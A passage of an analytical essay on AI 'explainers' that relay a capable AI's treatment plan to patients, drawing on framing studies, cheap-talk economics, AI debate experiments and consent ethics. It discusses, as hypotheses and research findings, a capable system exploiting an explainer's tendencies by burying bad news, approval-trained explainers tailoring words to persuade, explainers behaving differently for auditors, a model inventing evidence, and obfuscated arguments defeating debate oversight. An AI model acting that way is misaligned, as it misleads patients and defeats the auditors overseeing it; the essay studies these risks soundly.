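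Auditors also have to check more than the average distortion. *Soft Deception by Design*, a set of slides about AI summaries of hotel reviews, reports that the summaries inflated the reviews' sentiment by 0.23 on average, but by up to 0.45 for low-quality hotels, and that inflation was also greater for hotels with few reviews. An explainer with the same tendency would give the most false reassurance about the worst treatments and about those with the least evidence, which include the six-drug regimen. The capable system could also learn the explainer's fixed tendencies and write its plans to exploit them, for instance by moving bad news to the middle.

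An explainer's slant is easier to deal with only if three conditions hold. Developers must not train the explainer with a reward for approval, because it would then learn to fit its words to the patient. The explainer must behave the same way for auditors as it does for patients. Auditors must also see enough cases to find where its habits do the most harm.

### Telling the explainer to be neutral

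The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to be accurate and unbiased, but this doesn't work reliably. Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of an overgeneralised conclusion. Alessa and colleagues told one model to summarise without bias, leave nothing out and preserve the sentiment of the text. On product reviews, the share of summaries that changed the tone rose from 14.5 to 15.2 per cent, and the share that overemphasised the beginning rose from 7.0 to 22.9 per cent. On news interviews, the instruction slightly reduced changes of tone.

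More technical changes had better results, though often with drawbacks. Making the models' choice of words as predictable as possible reduced the odds of overgeneralisation by 76 per cent in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. Pastorino and Moosavi found that models framed less often when fine-tuned on the kind of summary in question. When Alessa and colleagues made a model less likely to choose negative words, it changed the tone of reviews slightly less often but overemphasised their beginnings far more often. UC San Diego reports that none of the 18 methods they tried worked in every case.

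### Fixed templates

A fixed template leaves the explainer less room to choose words. A public body would decide in advance which facts every explanation must contain, in what order and format, and the explainer would look up the answers. If 84 in 100 patients survived on the milder version of the regimen, the template might start like this.

| Out of 100 people who take it | Six-drug regimen | Milder version |
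|---|---|---|
| Alive after five years | 90 | 84 |
| Dead within five years | 10 | 16 |
| With lasting memory loss | 2 | 0 |

A template makes omissions visible. If nobody has tested memory, the explainer has to write "not known" in the last row, whereas in ordinary prose it could leave the subject out. The capable system also loses much of its influence over emphasis, because the explainer no longer summarises the system's text. The milder version gets its own column even if the system showed little enthusiasm for it.

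Macchi and Zulato provide the best evidence that the format matters, but their results also show that a fixed format can confuse readers. The running totals that McNeil and colleagues used were a fixed format, and about half of the readers in the third study thought the figures were wrong. A hospital that adopted that format would mislead every patient in the same way. Designers therefore need to test a template on people before anyone relies on it. There is still little evidence on alternatives. Macchi and Zulato tested a third format, which gives the deaths in each interval, but only with the results described as deaths, and two earlier groups of researchers disagreed about whether it removes the framing effect.

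A template also can't list everything that might matter to somebody, and it may have no row for an unexpected harm. The *Montgomery* test covers risks that the particular patient would consider significant, and a violinist may care about a slight tremor that most people would accept. If designers add a row for every possible concern, they will bombard people in the way the court condemned.

### Giving both figures

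An explainer can give both the survival and the mortality figures, as the template above does, but the pair may not be neutral. In the 1980s, researchers asked 208 visitors to an open house at the Ontario Cancer Institute and 216 nursing students about their preferences between drug therapies. Some read the probability of surviving, some the probability of dying and some both. The results suggested that preferences depended mostly on whether the description contained the word "survive". If so, a patient who reads both figures may respond much as if she had read only the survival figure.

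Giving both is still better than giving one, because the patient can at least see that they describe the same outcome. But the explainer has to put one first, and it could choose the order at random for each patient. Random order wouldn't remove the effect of order on any one patient, but it would prevent a consistent push in one direction. It would also let auditors fairly compare the two orders, which they couldn't do if the explainer chose the order to suit the patient.

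### Letting the patient lead

The patient could also choose the topics by asking questions. An explainer that answers only what she asks has less opportunity to shape the whole account. If its answers are brief, it also resembles the AI in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues that lost its advantage over human experts when its messages were limited. But that AI still moved opinion about as much as coached elite debaters did, so short answers reduce an explainer's influence only to what a very skilled human might have.

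Asking her own questions won't protect her from slanted answers either. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) found that people's political decisions could shift after they interacted with a biased model, and that prior knowledge of AI was only weakly associated with a smaller effect. As with Scientist AI's Predictor, she also has to think to ask about memory loss. No experiment described here compares patient-led questions with a prepared explanation for a medical decision, so the main reason to let her lead is respect for her priorities.

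The three remedies work better together. The patient could first receive a tested template with both figures, so she would learn about the memory risk, and then ask about whatever matters to her. To follow *Montgomery*, one component could read her history and choose extra topics from a public list, while another wrote the answers without seeing that history. The second component would then have less information for predicting which wording would persuade her. This is a reasonable design, similar to hiding the point values from the planner's language models, but nobody seems to have tested it.

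### Who explains the explainer?

Every check on the explainer seems to need another check. An auditor who reports that the explainer is fair has also chosen what to measure and how to describe it. A second auditor could examine her report, but someone would then have to examine his. If informed consent required a perfectly neutral account, the checking would never end, and no patient could ever have given informed consent to a human doctor.

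The patient only needs an account whose wording nobody chose in order to get a particular answer from her, and people can often check this without a third AI to interpret the capable system. Suppose auditors assign two versions of the explainer's template at random, and 75 per cent of patients accept after one and 58 per cent after the other. The difference shows that the wording affects patients' decisions. The auditors can then revise the template before the next patient arrives, and publish both versions so that anyone can object.

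Some of the checking also gets easier at each step. Perhaps nobody can follow how the capable system chose six drugs, but the explainer's task is narrower, and by Christiano's reasoning its auditor needs only about as much skill as the explainer. If developers make the explainer only as capable as its job requires, people with ordinary statistical training could do much of the audit. This is a reason to have a weak explainer write the final wording, even if a stronger model has to find the facts.

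None of these stopping points can show whether the 1 in 50 is correct, because an even-handed template can still contain a wrong number. They are also least reliable when something unexpected happens. If the explainer discovers a danger that the template doesn't cover, it must describe that danger to one patient in its own words, before any auditor has tested how people respond to the description. Developers could at least require the explainer to send the same words to the auditors and add the danger to the template for later patients.

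## Do several or opposed explainers serve the person better than one?

Auditors can correct an explainer's habits over hundreds of cases, but the patient hears about her own regimen once. If her explainer leaves out the memory loss, a second explainer might mention it before she signs. The second could do the same job as the first or contest what the first tells her. Economists have worked out what a listener gains from such arrangements when the speakers want something from her, and AI researchers have tested some of them with people.

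### What one biased speaker can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows something and a listener who acts on what she hears. Suppose the speaker is an explainer, the listener is a patient, and the best strength of treatment for her is a number *θ*, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 (no drugs) and 1 (the full dose of all six). Only the explainer knows *θ*. The patient wants a strength of *θ*, but the explainer wants her to choose *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the strength she chooses and the one they want. She can't check what the explainer says, and its words affect their losses only through her choice. Economists call this *cheap talk*.

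Exact reports can't stay credible under these conditions. Suppose *θ* is 0.5 and the bias is 0.1. If the patient believed exact figures, the explainer would say 0.6. If she learned to subtract 0.1, it would say 0.7, and so on. But a coarse message can stay credible, because an explainer that wants slightly more than the true value may still prefer "low" to "high" when "high" would lead to far too much.

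In equilibrium, the explainer reports only which of *N* intervals contains *θ*, and the patient chooses the midpoint of that interval. At a boundary *t* between two intervals, the explainer must be indifferent between the two messages, so the strength it wants has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the intervals below and above *t* have lengths *L*₁ and *L*₂, then

*t* + *b* = ½[(*t* − *L*₁/2) + (*t* + *L*₂/2)], which gives *L*₂ = *L*₁ + 4*b*.

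Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length *d*, the lengths add up to *Nd* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1. Since *d* must be positive, the number of usable messages is the largest *N* for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With a bias of 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the explainer can use at most two. Since 2*d* + 0.4 = 1, the lower interval's length, *d*, is 0.3. The patient learns only whether *θ* is below or above 0.3, and chooses 0.15 if it is below and 0.65 if it is above. With a bias of 0.25, the left side is 1 for two messages, so nothing the explainer says can inform her.

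In this model, "a small risk" means whatever explainers with that bias use it to mean. The choice of words doesn't matter, and Dean (2017), in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, remarks that the speaker could use the names of football teams.

A patient who can only accept or refuse may learn even less. According to *Signaling Games* (2007), Sobel's survey of the field, cheap talk conveys nothing when the speaker wants the same action whatever the truth is. An explainer that developers have rewarded for getting patients to accept is such a speaker. It would use whichever wording got the most acceptances for every regimen, good or bad, and a patient who understood this would ignore what it said.

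Although the model's assumptions about speakers are pessimistic, it assumes that the patient knows the explainer's bias and allows for it correctly, so she learns less than she could but isn't misled on average. Real people are easier to mislead. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could barely tell which persuaders made inaccurate claims.

### Adding a second speaker

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, extended the model to a listener who consults two experts in turn. They proved that consulting both never helps if the experts are biased in the same direction, and always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. Even then, the listener won't learn the exact truth if each expert speaks only once, but she may learn it in a longer debate where they can answer each other.

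The reason for the difference is fairly intuitive. If one explainer exaggerates the case for strong treatment, another that also favours strong treatment has little reason to correct it, while one that favours caution does. So the patient would gain nothing from having one explainer supplied by the system's developer and another by a hospital that also profits from the regimen. She would gain something if the second came from an insurer that would prefer to pay for a milder treatment. (In practice, even a second explainer with the same bias might know something that the first doesn't. Krishna and Morgan's result concerns what speakers will admit.)

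The opposing explainer doesn't need a strong bias. Later work on experts who speak at the same time suggests that, in the uniform case, a listener with many to choose from needs only the one with the smallest bias towards more treatment and the one with the smallest bias towards less, provided that stronger words always go with stronger treatment. If so, ten explainers with assorted interests would serve the patient no better than those two.

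*Signaling Games* describes another way to use two speakers. The patient asks both for the exact truth at the same time, follows them if they agree, and does something both dislike if they don't. For example, if both want her to have at least some treatment, she can refuse all of it when their accounts differ. If their biases are small enough for such a threat to work, neither gains by lying while the other tells the truth.

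I doubt a hospital could use this. The threat depends on two honest explainers never disagreeing, but if each misses 20 per cent of serious side effects and their errors have the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, one will catch a side effect that the other misses in nearly one case in five. A patient who carried out her threat would then lose a potentially life-saving treatment because of an honest mistake.

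More speakers can also leave a listener worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* considers speakers who have verifiable evidence but incur a cost to disclose it. Under some conditions, each discloses less when others may disclose too. For example, two companies might both decide not to pay for a new analysis of the memory data, each expecting the other to do it.

### An explainer with interests of its own

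An explainer that hears the capable system's account and passes on its own version is what economists call a *mediator*. Ivanov (2010) proved in *Communication via a strategic mediator* that, however much an expert's interests differ from a listener's, some mediator with interests of its own would serve the listener as well as the best neutral mediator, meaning a device that follows fixed rules and has no interests. So a stake in the outcome doesn't by itself make an explainer worse than a neutral one.

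*Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, which cites Ivanov's result, describes a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one. Oddly, a senior official with the opposite bias can help the minister by blurring the junior's reports, because the junior is then more willing to report truthfully.

Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, retell an example by Roger Myerson that shows why blurring can help. A man can contact a woman only by a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time. He sends it in one of two situations and not in the other. She knows which situation he is in if the pigeon arrives, but if it doesn't, she can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, so she reacts less strongly than she would if she knew he hadn't sent it. Her milder reaction makes him willing to use the pigeon honestly, although he could not have communicated through a reliable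 messenger.

In the patient's case, suppose the capable system favors stronger treatment than she does. If a report that she needs little treatment might be an error, she will choose somewhat more treatment than it suggests. Her choice is then closer to what the system favors, so the system has reason to make such reports more often.

The gain is usually small. Goltsman and colleagues calculated that in the uniform case, with a bias *b* of up to 0.5, the smallest error any mediator can achieve is *b*(1 − *b*)/3. The table compares this with direct talk. The error is the expected squared distance between the strength the patient chooses and the one best for her, and it would be 0.0833 if she had no advice.

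| Bias | Messages in direct talk | Error after direct talk | Error with the best mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |
| 0.25 | none informative | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | none informative | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

At a bias of 0.1, even a perfect mediator reduces the error by less than 3 per cent. Reducing the bias from 0.1 to 0.05 without a mediator would nearly halve the error. A mediator is most useful where direct talk has failed but the two sides' interests aren't too far apart. In *Beneficial mediated communication in cheap talk* (2014), Ivanov gives a condition for identifying such cases.

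According to *A strategic mediator who is biased into the same direction*, a mediator biased in the same direction as the expert can help, but only if the expert would have conveyed some information without the mediator. So if a powerful AI's own account would tell the person nothing, adding an explainer that is also biased toward acceptance can't help.

This theory gives little support for choosing an explainer with a carefully selected bias. Such an explainer would help by withholding or blurring some of what it hears, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to disclose material risks. The models also assume that the explainer knows only what the capable system tells it. If that system is aiming for consent whatever the truth is, the explainer can't extract information from its words, for the same reason that the person couldn't by talking to it directly. An explainer with its own trial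 records doesn't depend on the system's willingness to talk.

### When the speakers can prove things

Cheap talk is an extreme case, because patients and their doctors can check some claims. *Signaling Games* also covers speakers who can withhold evidence but can't fake it. A pianist can prove by playing that she is at least fairly good, but she can't prove that she is no better than that. In these models, listeners can learn a great deal from silence, because a missing result suggests a bad one if everyone with a good result would show it.

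A patient could reason in this way about a template with "not known" beside memory loss, but only if she knows that somebody could have tested for it. An opposed explainer may therefore help most by telling her which evidence is missing. Experiments on debate give some idea of how well people use an opponent's evidence.

### Consultancy and debate

In what researchers call *consultancy*, a single adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer, tries to convince a judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared consultancy with debate between two opposed advisers, using questions about science-fiction stories. The advisers were language models that could read the full story, and the judges were people or other models who had not read it.

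Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters were copies of the same model and argued for three rounds. The consultant argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the rest, and the judge didn't know which. All transcripts were limited to 900 words. Software marked each quotation that matched the story exactly, and the judges were told not to trust unmarked ones.

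| What the judge had | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues estimate that people who can read the stories get at least 89 per cent of such questions right, so debate made up for most of what the human judges didn't know. When judges chose the wrong answer after a consultancy, the most common reason was that they hadn't got the crucial quotations out of a consultant who was arguing for that answer. The patient who doesn't think to ask about memory has the same difficulty. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to bring up the missing passage.

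The team also made the advisers more persuasive, for example by having a model write up to 16 versions of an argument and sending the one that seemed most likely to convince the judge. This made model judges less accurate when they heard a single consultant, but more accurate when they heard two debaters. The debaters had improved more at arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. Competition can therefore change the effect of an approval reward, and Wei and colleagues' prosecutor, which learned to invent evidence, faced no defence lawyer.

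These results don't show that a debate would serve the patient better than one honest explainer, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose people are right 95 per cent of the time after hearing a truthful consultant and 61 per cent after a misleading one, which would average 78 per cent. Debate, at 88 per cent, would then beat a single explainer only if that explainer misled people in more than about a fifth of cases. I invented the 95 and 61 figures, but any realistic split has such a threshold. A hospital therefore gains less from adding an opponent if it can make its single explainer better.

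Other experiments found smaller gains or none. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which used human debaters on the same kind of question, notes that earlier debates of only one or two turns had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues report that its own debates with language models had no positive results either. The later success may therefore be partly due to better debaters.

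Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the comparison in 2024 to mathematics, programming, logic and images, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. Compared with letting the judge answer unaided, debate helped when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. The six-drug regimen combines the two situations, because the explainers may have records that the patient hasn't seen but would also have to convince her of a prediction that doesn't follow from any record.

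*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people with differing prior beliefs about COVID-19 to judge claims about it. After a debate, the human judges were right 70.1 per cent of the time, and language models that imitated them were right 78.5 per cent of the time. A patient might see this as a reason to let a model judge the debate for her, but she would then depend on a third AI.

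### Disputes that a patient can settle

Opposing explainers help most when they narrow a large disagreement to a small one that the listener can check. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei used this idea in 2018 when they proposed debate as a safety method. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument if the debaters keep disputing smaller parts of it until one simple claim is left. If a case rests on 1,000 claims and each exchange halves the number in dispute, ten exchanges leave one.

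Suppose one explainer tells the patient that two of the drugs cause lasting memory loss, and another tells her that they don't. The second admits that patients' memory declined in a trial but claims that it recovered within a month. The first then shows her the line in the trial report that gives the patients' scores after a year. She can read that line without knowing any pharmacology, but she needs to know that it comes from a real report. Khan and colleagues expect debate to work only where debaters can ground their arguments in verifiable evidence. They point out that without the quotation software, a debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer is true.

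Two explainers debating a combination of six drugs may never reach a claim the patient can check. One predicts a harmful interaction, the other predicts none, and neither can point to anyone who has taken all six. The patient would still learn that two informed models disagree, which she would not learn from a single confident explainer.

Errors can also be hard to find in a long argument. Around 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on counterintuitive physics questions and encountered what Barnes called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A debater makes a false case in so many steps that the opponent knows it must be wrong somewhere but can't say where. An explainer that correctly suspected a danger might be unable to find the false step in a 60-page justification of the regimen.

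If both explainers have the same blind spot, neither will bring up the missing fact. The debate may even make things worse, because a patient who has heard two sides argue for half an hour could reasonably think she has heard everything important.

The better talker may also win. Khan and colleagues rated debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, under which a debater rated *D* points above its opponent wins with probability

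1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Suppose that arguing for the truth adds 100 points to a debater's Elo rating. The truthful debater would then win 64 per cent of debates against an equally skilled opponent, but only 36 per cent against one who is 200 points more skilled. Khan and colleagues measured accuracy in debates between copies of one model, so skill was equal by design. A hospital that let the capable system itself argue against a weaker explainer would lose that safeguard, and the best debater would be arguing for the plan.

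### Deciding alone

The judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were better prepared than most patients. The team trained 30 paid judges and kept the 21 who did best in a test phase, assessed partly on how well they explained their answers. Those 21 then had four weeks for 47 questions. A seriously ill person may have only an afternoon, and may be in pain or frightened.

The reading alone would be a burden. A 900-word debate takes just under 4 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so debates on ten separate risks would take about 38 minutes, before she began weighing the risks against each other. She might give up halfway and side with whichever debater sounded kinder. Letting her question the debaters may not help, since human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions.

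A patient also can't set difficult cases aside. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 88 to 94 per cent when they kept only the judgments people made with at least 75 per cent confidence, which covered 65 per cent of the questions. This implies that judges were right about 77 per cent of the time on the rest. A developer can discard the less confident judgments, but a patient who is unsure after a debate still has to accept or refuse, and putting off the decision may amount to refusing.

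The explainers should debate the facts, such as whether the memory loss lasts or how many people have it, but not whether she should accept the regimen. A debate over her choice would force one explainer to argue against the regimen even if it suited her, and would turn a decision about her own values into a contest.

For these reasons, I would hold most of the debate before the patient arrives. One explainer would draft the account and an opposed one would attack it. Both would have access to the same trial records, and a human pharmacist would check quotations. The patient would receive the agreed facts, then any risk the two still disputed, with each side's best evidence in a sentence or two. She could also read the full exchange.

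Under this rule, a risk stays out of her account only if both explainers miss it or agree to leave it out. The opponent could defeat the purpose by disputing everything, so the hospital would have to limit it to perhaps five points and guess which five matter to her.

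## Is consent given on an intermediary's word informed consent?

The patient has to decide on somebody else's word, whether one explainer prepares the account she receives or two argue over it first. Many patients already do this. Medical interpreters pass on what doctors say to patients who don't speak their language, and in the United States independent advocates advise people who offer to be living organ donors. Research on interpreters and advocates suggests some of what could go wrong with an explainer. Philosophers disagree about whether consent given this way is informed.

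### What interpreters get wrong

*Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (Flores, Abreu and colleagues, 2012) analysed recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two largest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. It found 1,884 interpreting errors, 18 per cent of which had potential clinical consequences.

| Interpreter | Visits | Share of errors with potential clinical consequences |
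|---|---|---|
| Professional | 20 | 12% |
| Untrained | 27 | 22% |
| None | 10 | 20% |

On this measure, using an untrained interpreter was no better than having no interpreter. Professionals with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, and 2 per cent of their errors were potentially consequential. Those with less training made a median of 33, and 12 per cent of theirs were potentially consequential. Multiplying these figures suggests, very roughly, one potentially consequential error every four visits for the first group and four per visit for the second. Years of experience made no detectable difference. A hospital choosing an AI explainer might therefore ask how its developers trained it for this job rather than how long it has been in use.

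Unlike Flores and colleagues, Gerger, Graf and colleagues (2025) assigned interpreters at random in *Prohibiting Babel*. Before surgery, anaesthetists at Vienna's general hospital telephoned 60 patients who spoke little German to explain general anaesthesia. Half had a professional interpreter on the line, and half had a relative, friend or other layperson. Another 30 patients spoke fluent German and needed no interpreter. A researcher then asked all 90 whether they had understood, and tested what they remembered.

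At least 97 per cent of the patients reported a good understanding. But in the group with lay interpreters, only 27 to 67 per cent could recall any given fact, such as when to stop eating before the operation. The patients with professional interpreters remembered about as much as the fluent speakers. The groups were small, and the doctors knew which kind of interpreter each patient had. Still, the patients who had missed the most didn't seem to know it, so a hospital can't rely on patients' own reports of understanding to find out whether an explainer works.

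Better interpreting doesn't fully close the gap either. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* describes a US hospital that put interpreter phones at the bedside. The share of patients with limited English who gave adequate informed consent to surgery rose from 29 to 54 per cent, but remained lower than among English speakers.

An explainer has a harder job than any of these interpreters because it must be the first to put the risks of the six-drug regimen into words. The anaesthetist had already put the facts into words for the interpreter, and another bilingual person could check the translation.

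### Advocates for living donors

A kidney donor gains no medical benefit from the operation, which the hospital performs to help someone else. Before the first transplant from a living donor, the surgeon Joseph Murray assembled a separate team to care for the donor. A liver donor's death in 2002 led New York State to review donors' care, and in 2007 the US government made independent advocates for donors compulsory.

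The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* on staffing bars a donor's advocate from routinely taking part in transplant work. The advocate must still know about transplantation, medical ethics and informed consent, and be able to discuss family pressure with the donor. The advocate must also represent and advise the donor, protect their interests, respect their decision and ensure that it is informed and free from coercion.

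These duties can conflict, as a survey of 120 advocates showed. *A National Survey of Independent Living Donor Advocates* (Steel, Dunlavy and colleagues, 2012) concluded that the profession needed practice guidelines. One survey question, reported in Steel and Humar's slides *The Independent Living Donor Advocate*, described a donor who understood the dangers, had the medical team's approval and wanted to go ahead, but whose advocate believed that surgery would harm the donor. Half of the advocates (50.7 per cent) would have refused to approve the operation, and 20.3 per cent would have approved it. Whether a donor's informed decision was approved could therefore depend on the hospital.

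Their independence also varied. Of those who answered a question about pay, 41 per cent said the transplant centre had hired and paid them for the role, and 47 per cent said they did it as part of another paid job.

In *The Independent Living Donor Advocate*, a 2015 guidance document, Hays, LaPointe Rudow and colleagues recommend that advocates have somebody outside the transplant programme to report to. They also want advocates to be able to stop a donation if the donor is unwilling, uninformed or at high risk of coercion, but not because the advocate disagrees with the medical assessment. They accept that an advocate from outside the centre needs extra training to understand the risks to a particular donor. They had no data on which arrangements gave donors the best results.

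The narrow veto is a good model for an explainer, except that the explainer shouldn't be able to refuse treatment on the patient's behalf. A donor whom an advocate turns down remains healthy, but the patient may die without the six drugs. Her explainer should be able to delay the treatment while somebody explains the memory risk again, but not merely because it thinks she is choosing badly.

### Does she have to understand?

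Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, calls consent *valid* when it releases someone from a duty, such as the duty not to give a patient drugs without her permission. He asks how much of what a doctor must disclose the patient also has to understand. Patients regularly fail to understand basic facts about their treatment, so if valid consent required them to understand everything a doctor must disclose, malpractice would be widespread. Insisting on that standard would also rule out valuable treatment and research if no reform could make patients understand.

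According to Dougherty, philosophers have defended three positions. The first, held by Beauchamp and Faden among others, requires the patient to understand the treatment, its purpose, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives, but allows her to learn about them from anyone. An expert patient might need no disclosure at all. Under this position, it doesn't matter that an explainer's account comes from a second AI.

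Suppose the explainer tells a patient that 1 in 50 patients suffers lasting memory loss from the treatment, when the true figure is 1 in 5. Some work that Dougherty cites requires the patient's beliefs about the treatment to be true, while other work requires only that they be justified. Her consent fails the stricter standard. It could meet the looser one, but only if she had good reason to rely on the explainer.

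Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill defended the second position in 2007. They see consent as a transaction between two parties who must communicate successfully. The doctor must disclose the relevant facts and the patient must understand them. For the patient with the six-drug regimen, information must also get back to the hospital. If she answers, "Yes, as long as you stop if I start forgetting things," and the explainer records only the yes, she and the hospital have agreed to different things, even if she understood the regimen perfectly.

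The third position requires less of the patient. The doctor must take reasonable steps to disclose everything relevant, but the patient needs to understand only that she is consenting and roughly what will happen to her. On this view, she could validly consent to the six drugs while believing that the 1 in 50 referred to headaches, provided the explainer had given her a clear account. This makes valid consent easy to obtain, but it lets her consent without understanding the fact most likely to change her mind.

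Dougherty thinks all three positions are too simple. He argues that valid consent has several informational conditions, each with its own justification and each covering different facts.

A disclosure condition makes consent invalid if the patient gave it because the other party failed in a duty to help her decide. This duty covers only what that party could reasonably be expected to know. In Dougherty's example, a researcher in 1900 gives a patient a radium enema without knowing that radioactivity is dangerous. A researcher in 2000 does the same, but knows the danger and doesn't tell the patient. Only the second researcher has broken the duty to disclose.

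Dougherty doesn't discuss AI, and the regimen doesn't clearly match the case of either of his two researchers, because the hospital's staff don't know about the memory loss but the system they are using has that information. If a few simple questions to the system would have revealed the danger, the hospital looks more like the researcher of 2000, because it could reasonably have been expected to ask. If even the system had no information about the danger, the hospital is like the researcher of 1900.

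Another condition is understanding, which can be missing even when everybody has tried their best. Dougherty imagines a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter and a medic who speaks none of her language. Moving her carries a 50 per cent chance of paralysis. Engineers could free her safely, but the shelter has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing and killing her before they arrive. The medic can communicate only the idea of moving her, and she gives a thumbs-up. Dougherty argues that this isn't valid consent, because she doesn't know about the paralysis or the alternatives. The medic has to act in her best interests instead.

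The patient would be in a similar position if the hospital knew about the memory loss but she hadn't understood any explanation of it. She couldn't accept a risk she didn't know existed. However, Dougherty doesn't require her to grasp every detail. Someone who has tried and failed to understand a side effect can still accept the risk if she knows that a bad outcome is possible and has some idea of how likely and how serious it is. An explainer might be unable to convey what the lapses would be like, but it could tell her that 1 patient in 50 suffers permanent harm serious enough to end many careers, and she could accept that risk.

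(He also endorses, more tentatively, a condition that she understand the basic nature of what she is permitting. Agreeing to a surprise seems to be a counterexample.)

Dougherty's position fits the patient's case best, because it explains why the hospital's efforts and her own understanding both matter. It also implies that she needs to understand only the central facts: the major risks and benefits, and the other options.

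*AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) argues that some AI systems change how they work over time, so nobody can know when a patient consents what the system will later do, which makes informed consent impossible. But people seem able to consent under similar ignorance elsewhere, and the article concludes that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed if institutions protect the person's autonomy.

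This would help if the capable system adjusted the six drugs monthly in response to blood tests. The patient can't know in January what she will take in June, but she could agree to a process in which an independent explainer describes each change and she can refuse it. The argument is less persuasive for the original regimen's risk of memory loss. Somebody can discover that risk and tell her about it, so good institutions don't justify leaving her ignorant of it.

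### Trust in facts and trust in advice

A patient who relies on an explainer can still understand what they are agreeing to. Nearly everything patients know about their treatment comes from people they trust. In one of Dougherty's cases, a nurse tells a patient that the procedure will be a biopsy, and the patient takes the nurse's word for it and agrees. The consent is valid because the patient can conceive of a biopsy and is agreeing to one, even though the patient hasn't verified what the nurse said.

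It matters more whether the patient relies on the explainer for facts or for the decision itself. If it tells her that 1 patient in 50 loses some memory and she believes it, she can weigh that risk against five years of life and reach an answer the explainer might not have expected. But if she takes the drugs because it told her they were right for her, she has relied on it for the decision, and it no longer matters whether she knows about the memory loss.

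A patient may be entitled to skip the explanation. Dougherty argues that if a doctor has properly offered information and the patient chooses not to learn it, her ignorance of some facts doesn't invalidate her consent. But a patient who has waived information hasn't given *informed* consent, even if her consent is valid. An explainer that ends every account with a recommendation will make it easy for patients to skip the rest of it.

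To rely on the explainer sensibly, she has to know something about it. The most useful fact is probably how often explainers of this kind miss a serious side effect. Suppose 1 regimen in 10 has a serious side effect that the capable system leaves out of its summary, and that her explainer misses 20 per cent of these and never raises a false alarm. If it reports that it found nothing, the remaining chance of a hidden side effect is

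(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02.

With an explainer that misses 80 per cent, the probability would fall only from 0.1 to 0.08. Both explainers would use the same reassuring words. She doesn't need the formula, but somebody has to tell her how much "I found nothing" should reassure her. If the regimen is unlike any earlier one, the miss rate may be unknown, and somebody should tell her that too.

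The consenting person also needs to know where the explainer got its figures. A figure of "1 in 50" from a trial means something different from the same figure predicted by the capable system and passed on by the explainer.

Who pays for the explainer also matters. Hays and colleagues recommend that advocates describe the nature of their independence to donors. People seem to care about independence. In interviews for *Development of an intervention to improve access to living-donor kidney transplantation*, several participants objected to letting relatives of people who needed a kidney approach possible donors, because the relatives had a vested interest in finding a donor.

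Dougherty's argument helps decide whether the patient's consent is valid if the explainer doesn't tell her who pays it. He distinguishes facts that doctors disclose so that the public can hold them to account from facts that help the patient decide. Withholding the first kind is wrong but leaves her consent valid. Payment by the capable system's developer looks like the second kind, because it affects how much she should trust the 1 in 50 figure. If she would have refused had she known about the payment, there is a good case that her consent is invalid.

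### Chatbots in the consent conversation

Jemima Allen and colleagues suggested in 2024 that surgeons might delegate part of the consent conversation to a language model. Surgeons already delegate much of it to junior doctors, who often lack the time or knowledge to do it well. A model could answer a patient's questions for as long as she liked. Allen and colleagues concluded that this could be much better than current practice in at least some situations.

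The comparison with a tired junior doctor is fair, but easier to defend for operations such as gallbladder surgery, where the surgeon can notice if a chatbot leaves out a known risk.

In *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues also use informed consent as a model for explaining AI systems. They argue that an explanation can address what a particular person needs instead of covering everything. They warn that rules about explanations encourage bare-minimum compliance, and advise policymakers to ask for evidence.

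AI interpreters provide some evidence of how reliably software can convey medical information to patients. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared the app with human interpreters in six languages, using 14 passages of doctors' speech from real appointments, including every "ah" and "um". Professional translators put the results back into English, and a clinician judged the errors without knowing whether the app or an interpreter had made them. In one error, "sciatica" became "cyst". Clinically significant errors appeared in 33.3 per cent of the app's translations and 4.8 per cent of the interpreters'. The app's rate was 14.3 per cent for Spanish and Vietnamese and 42.9 per cent for Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili.

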